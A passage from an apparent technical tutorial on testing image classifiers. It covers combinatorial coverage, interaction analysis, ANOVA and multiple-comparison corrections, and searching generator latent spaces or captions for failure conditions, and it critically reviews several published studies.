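Three factors with two levels each have 12 possible pairs of levels. The table contains 10 of them, so its pairwise coverage is 0.83. It has no animal with hair that does not bear live young, and no ocean animal that does not bear live young, such as a penguin. A tester can also compute pairwise coverage for a set of photographs, using recorded facts such as the hour and the season.

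The measure can also compare two datasets. Lanus and Freeman describe a classifier that was trained to recognise aircraft in images of Southern California and did worse on images of Northern California. A classifier trained on the northern images showed no such drop on the southern ones. The northern images covered more of the southern pairs than the southern images did of the northern pairs. In related work, adding a few images chosen to fill in missing combinations improved accuracy more than adding the same number of randomly chosen images.

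The researchers describe another experiment that helps testers decide which factors to keep. They train a network without one combination and compare its results on test images with and without that combination. For aircraft in satellite images, the resolution, the type of landscape and the time of day affected both how many aircraft the network found and how often its detections were right. The maximum camera angle affected neither, so a tester could drop it to shrink the domain. This method requires a new round of training for every combination.

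A combination counts as fully covered once it appears, which makes sense in ordinary software, where a faulty combination usually fails every time. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) object that a learned model depends on how often a combination occurs in its training data. In their pilot study with several classical learning algorithms, uneven frequencies sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it, and more data did not always remove the effect. Testers should therefore not skip a combination merely because the training data contain an example of it. *Explainable Validation and Feature Reduction in Machine Learning* (Badorf, Durso and colleagues, 2026) also uses frequencies instead of mere presence. *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* (Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues) applies combinatorial tests to language models that answer multiple-choice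 questions.

### Combining the strategies

The table uses the minivan domain to compare the costs.

| Strategy | Conditions to test | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor at a time | 38 | Seeing what each change does to a baseline | Never combines two changes |
| All combinations | 18,720 | Small domains or cheap images | Cost |
| Random choice | Any number | Estimating average accuracy over the domain | Can leave out small combinations |
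| Pairwise testing | At least 195 | Finding failures that need one or two levels | Can miss failures that need three |
| 3-way testing | At least 1,170 | Finding failures that need up to three levels | Expensive when factors have many levels |
| Fractional factorial design | 16, with two levels per factor | Estimating the size of each effect | Can mix up effects, and leaves out most levels |
| Genetic search | Any number | Finding many bad conditions quickly | No guarantee for untested combinations |
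| Bayesian optimisation | Any number | The same, when a few results predict the rest | Can miss failures unlike those already found |

A tester can combine the methods. Bayesian optimisation needs some results to start from, and a pairwise suite can supply them in place of the ten random conditions. In the dog study, 61 conditions would have taken about 12 hours, and the search could have used the rest of the budget to look for more failures near the worst results. If the suite produces a low score that the predictor did not forecast, the tester should try neighbouring conditions by hand, because a predictor that only adds up separate effects will tend to treat the result as noise.

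## Tracing failures to their causes

A round of testing produces a list of conditions with the classifier's accuracy under each. To fix a failure, the developer has to know which factors in the condition caused it. If blur causes the errors, a better lens may help, but if darkness does, the camera needs a lamp.

### Main effects and interactions

Suppose that a tester has measured a road-sign classifier with and without blur, by day and in the dark:

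| | Sharp | Blurred |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 98% | 95% |
| Dark | 94% | 60% |

The effect of each factor, averaged over the levels of the other, is called its main effect:

$$\text{blur: } \frac{95+60}{2}-\frac{98+94}{2} = -18.5 \qquad \text{dark: } \frac{94+60}{2}-\frac{98+95}{2} = -19.5$$

Neither figure describes what happens in any one condition. Blur lowers the score by 3 points in daylight and 34 in the dark, and −18.5 is the midpoint of those two effects. The average loss in use equals that midpoint only if half the images are dark. If 5% are dark, the average loss is $0.95 \times 3 + 0.05 \times 34$, or about 4.6 points.

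The interaction is the difference between the effect of blur in the dark and its effect by day:

$$(60-94)-(95-98) = -31$$

Adding the separate losses gives the same figure. Blur alone lowers the score by 3 points and darkness alone lowers it by 4, so a tester who had only tried them separately would predict 91% for the combination, which is 31 points too high. Statisticians often quote half the interaction, −15.5, to put it on the same scale as the main effects.

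Adding the losses is only one way to make the prediction. Arif and colleagues multiply the accuracies, which gives $0.95 \times 0.94$, or 89%. Multiplying the odds of a correct answer gives 86%. The measured 60% is far below all of these predictions, so there is an interaction whichever method is used. When the losses are larger, the choice of method can determine whether there is an interaction. If two factors each reduce a perfect classifier's accuracy to 60%, adding the losses predicts 20% for both together and multiplying the accuracies predicts 36%. If the measured accuracy is 36%, the interaction is +16 points by the first method and zero by the second.

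To check whether two factors act independently, Arif and colleagues compare the measured accuracy $\hat r$ with the predicted accuracy $r$ in each combination, using $N$ images:

$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(\hat r - r)^2}{r(1-r)/N}$$

With 100 dark, blurred images, this comes to about 90. For a single combination, it would exceed 3.84 by chance only 5% of the time. The formula treats $r$ as exact, but $r$ is calculated from measured accuracies that have their own errors, so a result just above 3.84 is weak evidence.

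### Analysis of variance, regression and rules

With many factors and levels, comparing conditions by eye becomes hopeless. Analysis of variance tests whether the averages for the levels of a factor differ by more than the scatter within each level would produce. If $N$ images fall into $k$ groups, one per level, with $n_g$ images and average $\bar a_g$ in group $g$, the F ratio is

$$F = \frac{\sum_g n_g(\bar a_g-\bar a)^2/(k-1)}{\sum_g\sum_{i \in g}(a_i-\bar a_g)^2/(N-k)}$$

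where $a_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\bar a$ is the average over all images. If the factor makes no difference, F is usually close to 1.

With 100 images in each of the four conditions, the numerator for blur is 3.42 and the denominator is 0.107, so F is 32. If blur had no effect, F would exceed 3.9 in only 5% of such experiments. A two-way analysis, which includes both factors and their interaction together, gives F values of 37 for blur, 41 for darkness and 26 for the interaction, all well above what chance alone would usually produce.

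F grows with the number of images as well as the size of the effect, so a small effect can produce a high F. With 1,000 images per condition and the same accuracies, all the F values would be about ten times as high. A tester should therefore report the loss of accuracy in percentage points along with F.

Functional analysis of variance measures how much each factor, pair of factors or larger group contributes to the variation in accuracy across the whole domain. In the example, blur accounts for 36%, darkness for 39% and their interaction for 25%. Metzen and colleagues applied this method to their minivan pictures, but instead of accuracy they analysed the median probability that a classifier gave to each wrong class. Colour and background together explained much of the confusion with police vans but little of the confusion with snowplows. A developer should therefore analyse each kind of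 error separately, because a total error rate would mix the two patterns.

Regression expresses the results as a formula. With $x_1 = 1$ for blur and $x_2 = 1$ for darkness, and 0 otherwise, the example becomes

$$\hat a = 98 - 3x_1 - 4x_2 - 31x_1x_2$$

If the tester leaves out the last term, the best-fitting formula is $105.75 - 18.5x_1 - 19.5x_2$. It predicts more than 100% accuracy for clear images, a sign that the formula is wrong.

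Regression is most useful when the tests cover the levels unevenly. In their dog study, Le Coz and colleagues plotted the average accuracy at each level of colour, location and the other factors, using 300 conditions chosen by Bayesian optimisation. This kind of search concentrates on combinations with low accuracy, which can distort the averages. Suppose that accuracy is 95% by day and 75% at night for dogs of every colour. If 80% of the tests on blue dogs are at night, but only 20% of those on brown dogs are, the average accuracy is 79% for blue and 91% for brown, although colour has no effect. A regression on colour and time together would attribute the difference to time, as long as the search had also tested some blue dogs by day.

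Le Coz and colleagues also charted accuracy for every pairing of weather and location. Such a chart can show a joint effect that the averages for individual levels of each factor hide, but a reader can't look through a chart for every pair of factors.

A decision tree can find failure conditions automatically and express them as rules. It splits the conditions by the factor that best separates high accuracies from low ones, then splits each part again. In the example, it would split first by light (96.5% against 77%) and then split the dark images by blur (94% against 60%). The resulting rule, that accuracy is 60% on dark, blurred images, describes a failure condition. However, because the tree is built one split at a time, it can miss two factors that matter only together. With many factors available, it will also produce rules that fit only noise, so the tester must check each rule on new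 images.

### When one failing test has several explanations

A small suite can reveal a failure without showing what causes it. Suppose that in the four-test pairwise suite for time, weather and focus, only test 110 fails, which uses sharp pictures of rainy nights. The other tests included night, rain and sharp focus separately and passed, so no single level causes the failure. But each pair of levels appears in only one test, so the failure could come from night with rain, night with sharp focus, or rain with sharp focus, or it might require all three levels. Sharp focus seems unlikely to contribute, but the results do not rule it out.

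Three more tests settle the question if there is only one cause. Each differs from the failing test in one factor:

| Extra test | Condition | Pair to blame if this test also fails |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | night, rain, blurred | night and rain |
| 100 | night, dry, sharp | night and sharp focus |
| 010 | day, rain, sharp | rain and sharp focus |

If all three pass, the failure needs all three levels.

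The number of possible causes grows quickly with the number of inputs. In *BayesFLo*, Ji, Mak and colleagues (2024) count 59,048 combinations of levels that could cause a failure in a program with only ten two-level inputs. Their main example is a program with 12 inputs that helps aircraft avoid collisions. It failed 2 of the 19 tests in a pairwise suite.

A reader can narrow down the cause from the published results, assuming both failing tests failed for the same reason. The two tests have five levels in common, which can form 31 combinations. Any combination that also appears in a passing test can't be the cause, which leaves four. The shortest has three levels and matches the documented fault, and the other three contain it. The suite included this combination by chance, because a pairwise suite is guaranteed to cover only pairs of levels.

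Ji and colleagues replace the assumption with probabilities. Before looking at the test results, they assign each combination a probability of being a cause. Shorter combinations start with higher probabilities, and engineers can raise them for inputs they distrust. The probabilities are then updated with the test results. If a few combinations end up with high probabilities, the developer knows where to look, but if the probability is spread over hundreds, finding the fault will take a lot of work.

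A tester can also prevent ambiguity by using a locating array, a suite in which every possible set of causes, up to a chosen number and size, would produce a different pattern of failures. Dougherty, Green and Kim (2023) note in *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* that earlier methods could build such suites for at most one cause of up to three levels. Their own algorithm handles larger combinations. It can require the patterns to differ in several tests, so that one stray result does not point to the wrong cause.

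Classifier tests need that margin because their results are accuracies, not simple passes or failures. If the required accuracy is 90%, a condition that scores 91% on 50 images passes, but this does not rule out the combinations in that condition as causes of failure. Tests that change one factor at a time are easier to interpret because the tester can compare two accuracies directly.

*Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* describes a search between a scenario that works and one that fails. The search treats the difference between them as a list of changes and tests scenarios with only some of those changes. Each test can pass, fail or remain unresolved. For generated images, "unresolved" would suit a condition that the generator could not draw.

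The orange minivan would be a good candidate for such a search. Metzen and colleagues tested the plain rear view, each of the four changes alone, and all four together, which makes 6 of the 16 possible combinations. Testing the other ten, which combine two or three changes, would show whether, say, an orange minivan in snow is enough to cause the confusion.

### Allowing for chance

An accuracy measured on a few dozen images is a rough estimate. For the 66% that the dog classifier scored on 50 pictures of a blue dog, the 95% margin of error is

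$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.66 \times 0.34}{50}} \approx 0.13$$

The true accuracy therefore probably lies between 53% and 79%. Halving the margin takes four times as many images.

Comparisons between conditions are even less certain. For the white dog on the beach, the classifier made one error in sunshine and seven in rain. If rain made no difference, a gap at least this wide would appear in about 6% of such comparisons. The study contains thousands of pairs of conditions to compare, so this pair alone is weak evidence that rain matters.

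Picking the worst result from a long list makes this problem worse. Suppose that a classifier's true accuracy is 95% in all 1,032 conditions of the dog study and the tester generates 50 images for each. The average condition will show 2.5 errors, but the worst will show about nine by chance, an apparent accuracy of 82%. About 39 conditions will score 88% or less. A tester who reported the lowest scores as weaknesses of the classifier would be reporting noise. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the blue dog's 66%, since 17 errors would be practically impossible at a true accuracy of 95%.

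Correction for multiple comparisons sets a stricter standard as the number of tests grows. The Holm–Bonferroni method starts with p-values. Here a p-value is the probability of a result at least as bad as the measured one if the true accuracy were 95%. The tester sorts $k$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $i$-th with

$$\frac{0.05}{k-i+1}$$

and stops at the first one that exceeds its limit. The results before that point count as significant. The chance of even one false alarm is then at most 5%.

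With 1,032 conditions, the first limit is about 0.00005, so a condition needs at least 11 errors in 50 images, an accuracy of 78% or lower, to count as a failure. Without the correction, six errors would be enough. The correction therefore makes the test miss more failures. For example, a condition with a true accuracy of 80% has only about a 42% chance of reaching 11 errors.

Retesting on fresh images is a better use of the budget. The tester first selects every condition with six or more errors, which catches about 95% of the conditions with a true accuracy of 80%. Even if the classifier had no failing conditions, about 39 would be selected by chance. Retesting each of these on 200 new images takes 7,800 images, compared with 51,600 in the first round. With only 39 comparisons to correct for, the limit is 21 errors in 200 (89.5% accuracy), and a condition with a true accuracy of 80% will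 almost certainly have more errors than that.

The second round should exclude the images from the first. The tester chose which conditions to retest because they had unusually many errors, so including the old images would overstate their error rates. New images remove this bias, but a fault in the generator will usually recur. For example, if the generator draws dogs in the rain as cartoons in the first batch, it will probably do so in the second.

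### Sarkar's designed experiments

Sarkar uses analysis of variance to audit a network and decide what new training data it needs. The audit computes an F ratio for each factor from the network's loss on every image and applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction. It then sorts the problems into two types.

A coverage gap, or Type I gap, occurs when the training data contained few or no examples of some levels of a factor and the network does badly on them. The remedy is to add varied images with those levels. A Type II gap occurs when the network relies on a shortcut, a property that was correlated with the right answer in training but does not determine it. The audit classifies a gap as Type II when a nuisance factor has a significant F ratio and there is no coverage gap.

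For shortcuts, Sarkar generates pairs of images $a$ and $b$ that differ only in the nuisance factor, and trains the network to represent both in the same way. This adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + 0.5 \cdot \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(a,b) \in P} \frac{1}{d}\,\lVert \Phi(a)-\Phi(b)\rVert^2$$

Here $P$ is the set of pairs and $\Phi$ a list of $d$ activations inside the network.

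The first experiment used dSprites, a collection of simple white shapes. Sarkar trained a small network to tell squares, ellipses and hearts apart, using 30,000 images with two deliberate faults. Squares always appeared on the left, ellipses in the middle and hearts on the right, and only 5 of the 40 orientations occurred. In the second experiment, a network learned to outline three objects in artificial scenes. In its 500 training scenes, the material of the objects varied while five other factors stayed constant.

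| Experiment | Factor | F before repair | F after repair | Sarkar's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Shape | 219.7 | 8.3 | None, since shape is the right answer |
| Shapes | Size | 5.8 | 26.3 | None |
| Shapes | Orientation | 45.9 | 20.3 | Coverage gap |
| Shapes | Horizontal position | 2.1 | 1.0 | Shortcut |
| Shapes | Vertical position | 1.5 | 1.5 | None |
| Scenes | Light direction | 5.8 | 1.8 | Shortcut |
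| Scenes | Light intensity | 10.3 | 97.6 | Shortcut |
| Scenes | Background complexity | 89.8 | 9.8 | Shortcut |
| Scenes | Material | 1.5 | 0.1 | None |
| Scenes | Camera angle | 2.2 | 134.5 | None |
| Scenes | Occlusion | 5.9 | 2.6 | Coverage gap |

The audit flagged both planted faults in the shapes experiment, but its results were less clear-cut than the diagnoses suggest. Size and vertical position, which are also nuisance factors, were both significant before the repair. By Sarkar's rule they should have counted as shortcuts, although he had not planted a shortcut in either.

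Horizontal position, the real shortcut, had a lower F ratio than size because the audit does not test interactions. A network that ignored shape and answered "square" on the left, "ellipse" in the middle and "heart" on the right would be correct a third of the time at every position on balanced data, so position would have no main effect. Only the interaction between shape and position would reveal the shortcut, so a network that relied on it completely could pass the audit.

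The diagnosis for the scenes is also open to question. The training scenes all had plain backgrounds, so the network could not have learned to link background complexity with any answer. Its failures with complex backgrounds and with lighting both seem to come from gaps in training coverage.

The repair used 3,000 new images for the shapes: 2,000 with varied orientations and 500 pairs that differed in horizontal position. It used 100 new images and 200 pairs for the scenes. Sarkar compared the results with two simpler methods, drawing random images from the full balanced range and varying the nuisance factors widely, which is called domain randomisation. The score for scenes is mean intersection over union, which measures how well the network's outlines overlap the true ones and is 1 for a perfect match.

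| Training data added | Accuracy on shapes | Score on scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 0.948 |
| Targeted images, with the penalty | 75.1% | 0.998 |
| Targeted images, without the penalty | 79.0% | 0.9995 |
| Random balanced images | 82.4% | 1.000 |
| Domain randomisation | 85.1% | 1.000 |

The targeted images helped a great deal, but random balanced images helped more and required no diagnosis. Sarkar treats the random methods as ideal reference points because they draw on the full balanced data, but the audit also used balanced data, and a tester whose generator can set every factor can also set them at random. The results therefore do not show that diagnosing a failure leads to a better repair. Targeting may still be worthwhile where images are expensive or the domain is too large to cover at random, but these experiments did not test that.

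After the repair, the F ratios of some factors that Sarkar had not targeted were much higher. He suggests that a network prevented from using one nuisance factor relies on another instead. But F also rises when the scatter in its denominator shrinks. With a score of 0.998 on the scenes, the network had almost no errors left, so even a tiny difference between camera angles could produce an F of 134.5. The size of the loss at each angle would show whether the difference matters.

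Sarkar's plan of eight tests for five factors would mix main effects with the joint effects of pairs. NIST's *A 2^(3-1) design (half of a 2^3)*, part of a handbook of statistics, includes a catalogue that lists such a plan as resolution III, not IV as Sarkar labels it. In his plan, the fourth factor is at its high level whenever the first two are both high or both low. If the first two are blur and darkness and the fourth is a harmless change of background, the estimated effect of the background is

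$$\frac{98+60}{2}-\frac{95+94}{2} = -15.5$$

points, all of which comes from the interaction between blur and darkness. A worked example in the NIST handbook contains a similar trap. All eight tests of three factors give an effect of 1.5 for the second factor, but the recommended half of them gives 16.

The reported audits avoided this problem by using large balanced sets, with 400 images for the scenes, so the savings from a small design remain untested.

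The third experiment examined entanglement, a fault in which a generator meant to change one factor also changes another. Sarkar compared two generators of coloured shapes. One changed each factor separately. In the other, a "rough" style also made objects 30% larger and a "sketchy" style made them 21% smaller, so a rough medium-sized object was almost as big as a large one.

| Factor | F, separate factors | F, entangled generator |
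|---|---|---|
| Shape | 8.7 | 4.6 |
| Colour | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Size | 11.4 | 3.6 |
| Style | 2.4 | 7.1 |
| Position | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Style became more influential and size less so, as expected if part of the effect of size had been attributed to style. But the F ratio for shape fell by 4.1, almost as much as the ratio for style rose, although the generator did not link shape with style. The comparison also requires a faultless generator, which testers seldom have. Without the comparison, an F ratio of 7.1 for style would not show that size was responsible. Measuring the objects in the pictures would be a more direct check.

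### From a trigger to a cause

A controlled change supports a causal claim when the tester sets the factor, everything else stays the same or varies at random, and the correct label does not change. Blur filters come closest to meeting these conditions. The tester runs the classifier on the same 1,000 photographs before and after blurring, and if 80 answers change from right to wrong, the blur caused those errors. Photographs taken in real fog don't show that fog caused the errors, because they may also come from different roads or seasons.

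With a text-to-image model, the tester controls the picture only indirectly, through the prompt. When "raining" replaces "sunny" in the dog study, umbrellas tend to appear. The comparison still shows that changing the word lowers accuracy, but umbrellas that hide the dog may contribute more to the drop than the rain does. Le Coz and colleagues also noticed that the viewpoint sometimes differed from the one they had requested. A tester can separate such effects by varying them independently, for example with pictures of sunshine with an umbrella and rain without one.

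If real dogs in the rain also appear beside umbrellas, the failure matters to users whether the rain or the umbrella causes it. But the remedy depends on the cause. More training images of wet dogs won't help a classifier that fails when something covers part of the animal.

Accurate predictions do not show what causes a classifier's failures. A formula that links "raining" in the prompt with errors predicts equally well whether the rain or an umbrella in the image causes them. So although Le Coz and colleagues could predict accuracy well from the attributes in the prompt, this does not establish their conclusion that the attributes explain the failures.

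Even a well-established trigger doesn't explain why training made the classifier respond to it that way. Metzen and colleagues suggest that classifiers may mistake orange minivans for snowplows because snowplows are more often orange and more often stand in front of snowy forests. This explanation can't be complete, because all five classifiers were trained on ImageNet, yet some made the mistake far more often than others. The design of the network or the details of its training must also matter.

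Counting orange minivans and orange snowplows in ImageNet would show whether the suspected pattern exists. To show that the pattern causes the errors, a researcher would have to train the same network again on data without it, for example with as many orange minivans in snow as orange snowplows, and compare the error rates. Adding such pictures until the errors disappear is weaker evidence, because extra data can fix errors that the lack of that data did not cause. In Sarkar's shapes experiment, the causes in training are certain only because he introduced them himself.

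## Finding failure conditions that nobody listed

To find a failure condition that is missing from the list, such as a crayfish in a fishing net, the tester has to search without naming the factor first. The tester can change an image generator's input numbers until the classifier makes a mistake, then look at what changed in the image. The tester can also collect the classifier's mistakes and look for what they have in common.

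### Searching the latent space of StyleGAN2

In their 2022 study, Le Coz and colleagues searched the numbers inside StyleGAN2. A latent space is the set of number lists that a generator can turn into images. StyleGAN2 has three, and each list comes from the one before:

- $\mathcal{Z}$ contains random numbers from a normal distribution.
- $\mathcal{W}$ contains the output of a small network that receives those random numbers and the class of the image.
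- $\mathcal{S}$, or StyleSpace, contains "styles", numbers that scale the filters in each layer of the generator.

In the version that generates 1024 by 1024 pixel images, $\mathcal{Z}$ and $\mathcal{W}$ have 512 dimensions each and $\mathcal{S}$ has 9,088. The researchers worked in $\mathcal{S}$ because a single dimension there often controls a single visual property, such as the thickness of a stroke, though some dimensions can still affect several properties at once. Correctly and wrongly classified images were also more clearly separated in $\mathcal{S}$ than in $\mathcal{Z}$ or $\mathcal{W}$.

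The search begins with a sample of $N$ generated images. The tester knows the true class $y_n$ of each image, having specified it, and computes how much the classifier's score for that class would change if style dimension $j$ increased slightly. The average over the sample is

$$g_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\partial\, C_{y_n}(G(s^{(n)}))}{\partial s_j}$$

where $s^{(n)}$ is the list of styles for image $n$, $G$ turns styles into an image and $C_y$ is the classifier's score for class $y$. A large $g_j$, positive or negative, marks an influential dimension, and its sign shows which way to move to lower the score. The sample can include all classes or only one. A noisy 3 can pass for an 8, for example, while a 1 is harder to confuse with anything.

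To see what an influential dimension does, the tester starts from the average styles of a class and changes only that dimension, step by step, in the direction that lowers the score for the true class. Le Coz and colleagues call the image a corner case when that score reaches 0.50. They also plot accuracy against distance from the centre of the correctly classified images, where a faster drop means a less robust classifier.

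### Results on blurred and noisy digits

The researchers left half of the MNIST digits clean, blurred the other half and added noise to the blurred ones. A small network trained on this mixture classified 97% of the test images correctly. The researchers also trained StyleGAN2 on the mixture and measured its quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features of two sets of images and is 0 when their averages and spread match. The FID was very low, at 1.63, but it reflects the quality of ordinary samples from the generator, and a corner case may lie far from those.

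Of the ten most influential dimensions, three seemed to add noise, three deformed the digit, three hid part of it and one made it fainter. The researchers had planted both noise and blur, but they did not name blur among these dimensions. Every blurred digit in the training data was also noisy, so the generator was never trained on blur alone. The deformations are the more interesting find because nobody had listed them beforehand.

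The corner cases differed by digit. The 4 failed when it became noisy or lost its shape, but the 3 tended to turn into an 8, a 1 or a 5. If the picture now shows an 8, it marks a border between two digits instead of a failure. When the true digit scores 0.50, it still wins or ties, because no other digit can score higher. It can keep winning at much lower scores if the remaining probability is spread over several digits. A tester should continue until the classifier's answer changes and then check that a person still reads the original digit.

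As expected, the accuracy curve fell faster for a classifier trained only on clean digits than for the one trained on the mixture. The digits 3 and 9 were harder than 0 and 7. But the centre and the chosen dimensions vary from curve to curve, so the same distance can stand for different images. Testing both classifiers on the same set of images would be a fairer comparison. The researchers recommend measuring distance along a limited number of dimensions, such as 100, because the curve does not fall steadily when most or all of them are used. The slope therefore depends partly on how the tester draws the curve.

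### Problems with the ranking

Averaging can hide an important factor, because positive and negative effects cancel. Suppose one dimension controls stroke thickness, and half of the digits are thin and half are thick. Thickening the strokes raises the score for the true class by 0.3 per unit on the thin digits and lowers it by the same amount on the thick ones. The average is zero, so thickness falls to the bottom of the ranking, even though very thin and very thick strokes both cause errors. Averaging the absolute values gives 0.3 and keeps thickness near the top, but the tester has to choose the direction separately for each image.

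The ranking also depends on the units of each dimension. Suppose one dimension has a gradient of −0.5 and typically varies by 0.02, while another has a gradient of −0.05 and typically varies by 2. The first has the larger gradient, but its typical effect on the score is 0.01, compared with 0.10 for the second. Multiplying each gradient by the standard deviation of its dimension corrects the ranking. The tester should also report, in standard deviations, the shift that produced a corner case, because a shift of ten standard deviations produces a digit that nobody is likely to write.

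If the score is a probability, confident predictions contribute little to the average. The slope of a probability $p$ with respect to the evidence behind it is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but only 0.001 at $p = 0.999$. Images with less confident predictions therefore dominate the ranking. A tester can avoid this by using the raw scores that the network computes before converting them to probabilities.

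Changing one dimension at a time misses interactions, as Le Coz and colleagues acknowledge. It also overstates how far an image must move before the classifier fails. If ten dimensions lower the score equally fast and their effects add up, changing all ten together means each has to shift only a tenth as far as it would alone. In *VLTest* (2026), a method for models that take a picture together with a text, the tester first edits the picture's latent codes and the text's wording separately, then combines the edits to find failures that neither causes alone.

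The names of the dimensions are another weak point. The researchers chose them by looking at the pictures afterwards, and someone else might call the same change "fainter" or "thinner". The study also tested only generated digits. Applying the search to a real photograph requires finding the styles that would reproduce it, which Le Coz and colleagues left for later work.

### Generating images that make a classifier uncertain

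The same team then tried to build the classifier's doubts into the generator. Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2024), in *Explaining an image classifier with a generative model conditioned by uncertainty*, describe work first presented at a workshop in 2023. They measure confidence by the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability that the classifier assigns to its own answer:

$$u(x) = \max_i\, p_i(x)$$

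During training, the generator receives random numbers, a class and a requested confidence. The GAN's second network receives each image with its class and confidence, and predicts whether the image is real. For real images, the confidence comes from the classifier. The second network will therefore accept a generated image as real only if it looks like real images of that class and confidence. Training the generator this way requires the classifier's output but not its weights.

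The tester can request low confidence from the finished generator with many different random numbers to collect difficult images, or keep the random numbers fixed and lower the requested confidence to see how one digit becomes harder. On MNIST with blur and noise added to a random half of the images, the digits became harder mainly through changes in shape, noise and blur.

The generator matched the requested confidence only loosely. Requested and measured confidence roughly agreed on a simple two-dimensional problem with points in two interlocking half-circles. On digits, a request for 1.0 mostly produced images with a confidence near 1.0, but a request for 0.7 produced a wide range. An easy remedy would be to run the classifier on the generated images and discard those with the wrong confidence.

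A more serious limitation is that the method searches for low confidence rather than error. A digit that could be a 3 or an 8 should make a classifier uncertain, and the method does not separate such images from clear ones that the classifier handles badly. It also misses errors made with high confidence, which might occur when the classifier relies on a misleading background. Conditioning the generator on the probability of the true class instead would make it possible to find these errors, provided that the training data contain some.

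### Looking for the borders between classes

Zhu and Bayley (2021), in *Discovering Boundary Values of Feature-based Machine Learning Classifiers through Exploratory Datamorphic Testing*, search directly for the places where a classifier changes its answer. They look for pairs of inputs $a$ and $b$ with

$$f(a) \neq f(b) \quad \text{and} \quad \lVert a-b \rVert \le \delta$$

where $f$ is the classifier and $\delta$ a small distance. The search first needs two inputs with different answers. It can pick two at random, or start from one and keep changing it, either in a fixed direction or in random directions, until the answer changes. It then classifies the midpoint, replaces whichever end has the same answer and repeats. When each step halves the gap, 20 steps shrink it by a factor of about a million.

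They tried this on 48 classifiers trained on tables of data about red wines, mushrooms and bank customers. On average, 34% of the attempts found a border, and each border point took about 27 runs of the classifier. On the mushroom data, walking in a fixed direction found a border in only 4% of attempts, because it changes a single feature, and one feature alone seldom changes whether a mushroom is classified as edible. Random walks, which can change several features, found a border in 26%. A search that changes one style dimension at a time may miss image failures for the same reason.

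The search needs no labels, but it doesn't show whether a border is in the right place. With tabular data, an expert can read the result directly, for example that slightly more alcohol moves a wine up a grade, but with images someone has to look at the pictures.

In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) blended the styles of one class with those of a rival class and used repeated halving to find the smallest blend that changed the classifier's answer. They then asked people whether the resulting images were plausible examples of their class. People accepted 11 of 25 digits, 13 of 25 small colour photographs and 23 of 25 pictures of clothing.

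The researchers then moved each latent code $w$ towards the average code $\bar w$, a technique known as truncation:

$$w' = \bar w + \psi\,(w - \bar w)$$

With $\psi = 0.6$, people accepted 20 of 25 digits and 17 of 25 photographs. The accepted images were also more alike. This is a drawback when the aim is to find something unexpected, because truncation removes the unusual images first.

*Where Detectors Fail* (2026) concerns classifiers that distinguish AI-generated pictures from real ones. Its method, PROBE, uses feedback from such a classifier to steer a generator towards pictures that are hard for it to classify, which ordinary sampling rarely produces. The correct label cannot change during this search because every picture from the generator is AI-generated, so an answer of "real" is always an error.

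### Describing the failures in words

Testers who use latent directions or border points have to interpret the resulting images themselves. On a page about the doctoral thesis that grew out of the StyleGAN2 work, Le Coz lists synthetic extreme examples as the thesis's qualitative part and text descriptions of error-prone images as its semantic part. Text descriptions have the advantage that a tester can turn them into prompts and test them.

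Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, automated this process:

1. Generate many images of a class from a plain prompt, such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)", and measure how often the classifier fails.
2. Group the misclassified images by the wrong answer and by visual similarity.
3. Let a captioning model describe each group.
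4. Generate new images from each description and keep the descriptions that raise the failure rate.
5. Test the sentences of the description separately and drop unnecessary adjectives, to find a shorter one that works as well.

They applied this to a ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, and picked three classes at random. They chose by hand which wrong answer to investigate for each.

| Class | Wrong answer | Description found | All failures, before and after | This wrong answer, before and after |
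|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | Snow leopard | The background is green | 0.11%, 0.64% | 0.00022%, 0.0032% |
| Fly | Bee | It is on a flower | 0.48%, 4.11% | 0.0014%, 0.72% |
| Crayfish | Chain-link fence | It is in a net | 0.93%, 6.31% | 0.00047%, 1.73% |

The net makes the label "chain-link fence" 3,721 times as likely, but the classifier is still right on about 94% of the pictures. If the required accuracy is 90%, these figures don't make any of the three descriptions a failure condition. But the true failure rates may be much higher. The same classifier failed on 16% of the Persian cats, 8% of the flies and 18% of the crayfish in the ImageNet test set, so the generated pictures were far easier to classify than real ones.

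Wiles and colleagues repeated the test with other generators. With DALL·E 2, the classifier answered "bee" for none of 30 pictures of flies and for nine of 30 pictures of flies on flowers. The failure is therefore not a quirk of one generator, but it could still come from a quirk the generators share. They all learned from pictures in which insects on flowers are often bees, so some may draw a bee when the prompt asks for a fly. Someone would have to look at the nine pictures to find out. Among photographs from an image search, the wrong answers rose from zero to two in 30 for flies on flowers and from zero to four in 30 for crayfish in nets. Increases at least this large would occur by chance about 25% and 6% of the time, respectively.

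The search also missed a condition with a higher failure rate. When the researchers prompted the generator for Persian cats walking in snow, the failure rate was 8.15%, compared with 0.64% for the green background. The generator seldom draws cats in snow unless prompted to, so the first step had produced too few of these images for the search to detect the problem. Open-ended search can therefore miss conditions that the generator rarely draws, just as a written list can omit conditions that the experts forget.

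### Proposing attributes automatically

*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) starts from labelled photographs instead of generated ones. A language model that can read images proposes attributes of the main object, the background and the picture as a whole, partly by comparing pairs of photographs. The model then assigns each photograph a value for every attribute, and HiBug2 looks for combinations of values where the classifier's accuracy is low.

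HiBug2 searches quickly by skipping combinations of attribute values that match too few photographs. Adding a value to a combination can never increase the number of matches, so if fewer than ten photographs show a white bear indoors, the program can skip every longer combination that includes "white" and "indoors". For combinations of four attributes, this made the search 510 times as fast as trying them all. The program also removes a combination if the classifier is more accurate on it than on a shorter combination it contains.

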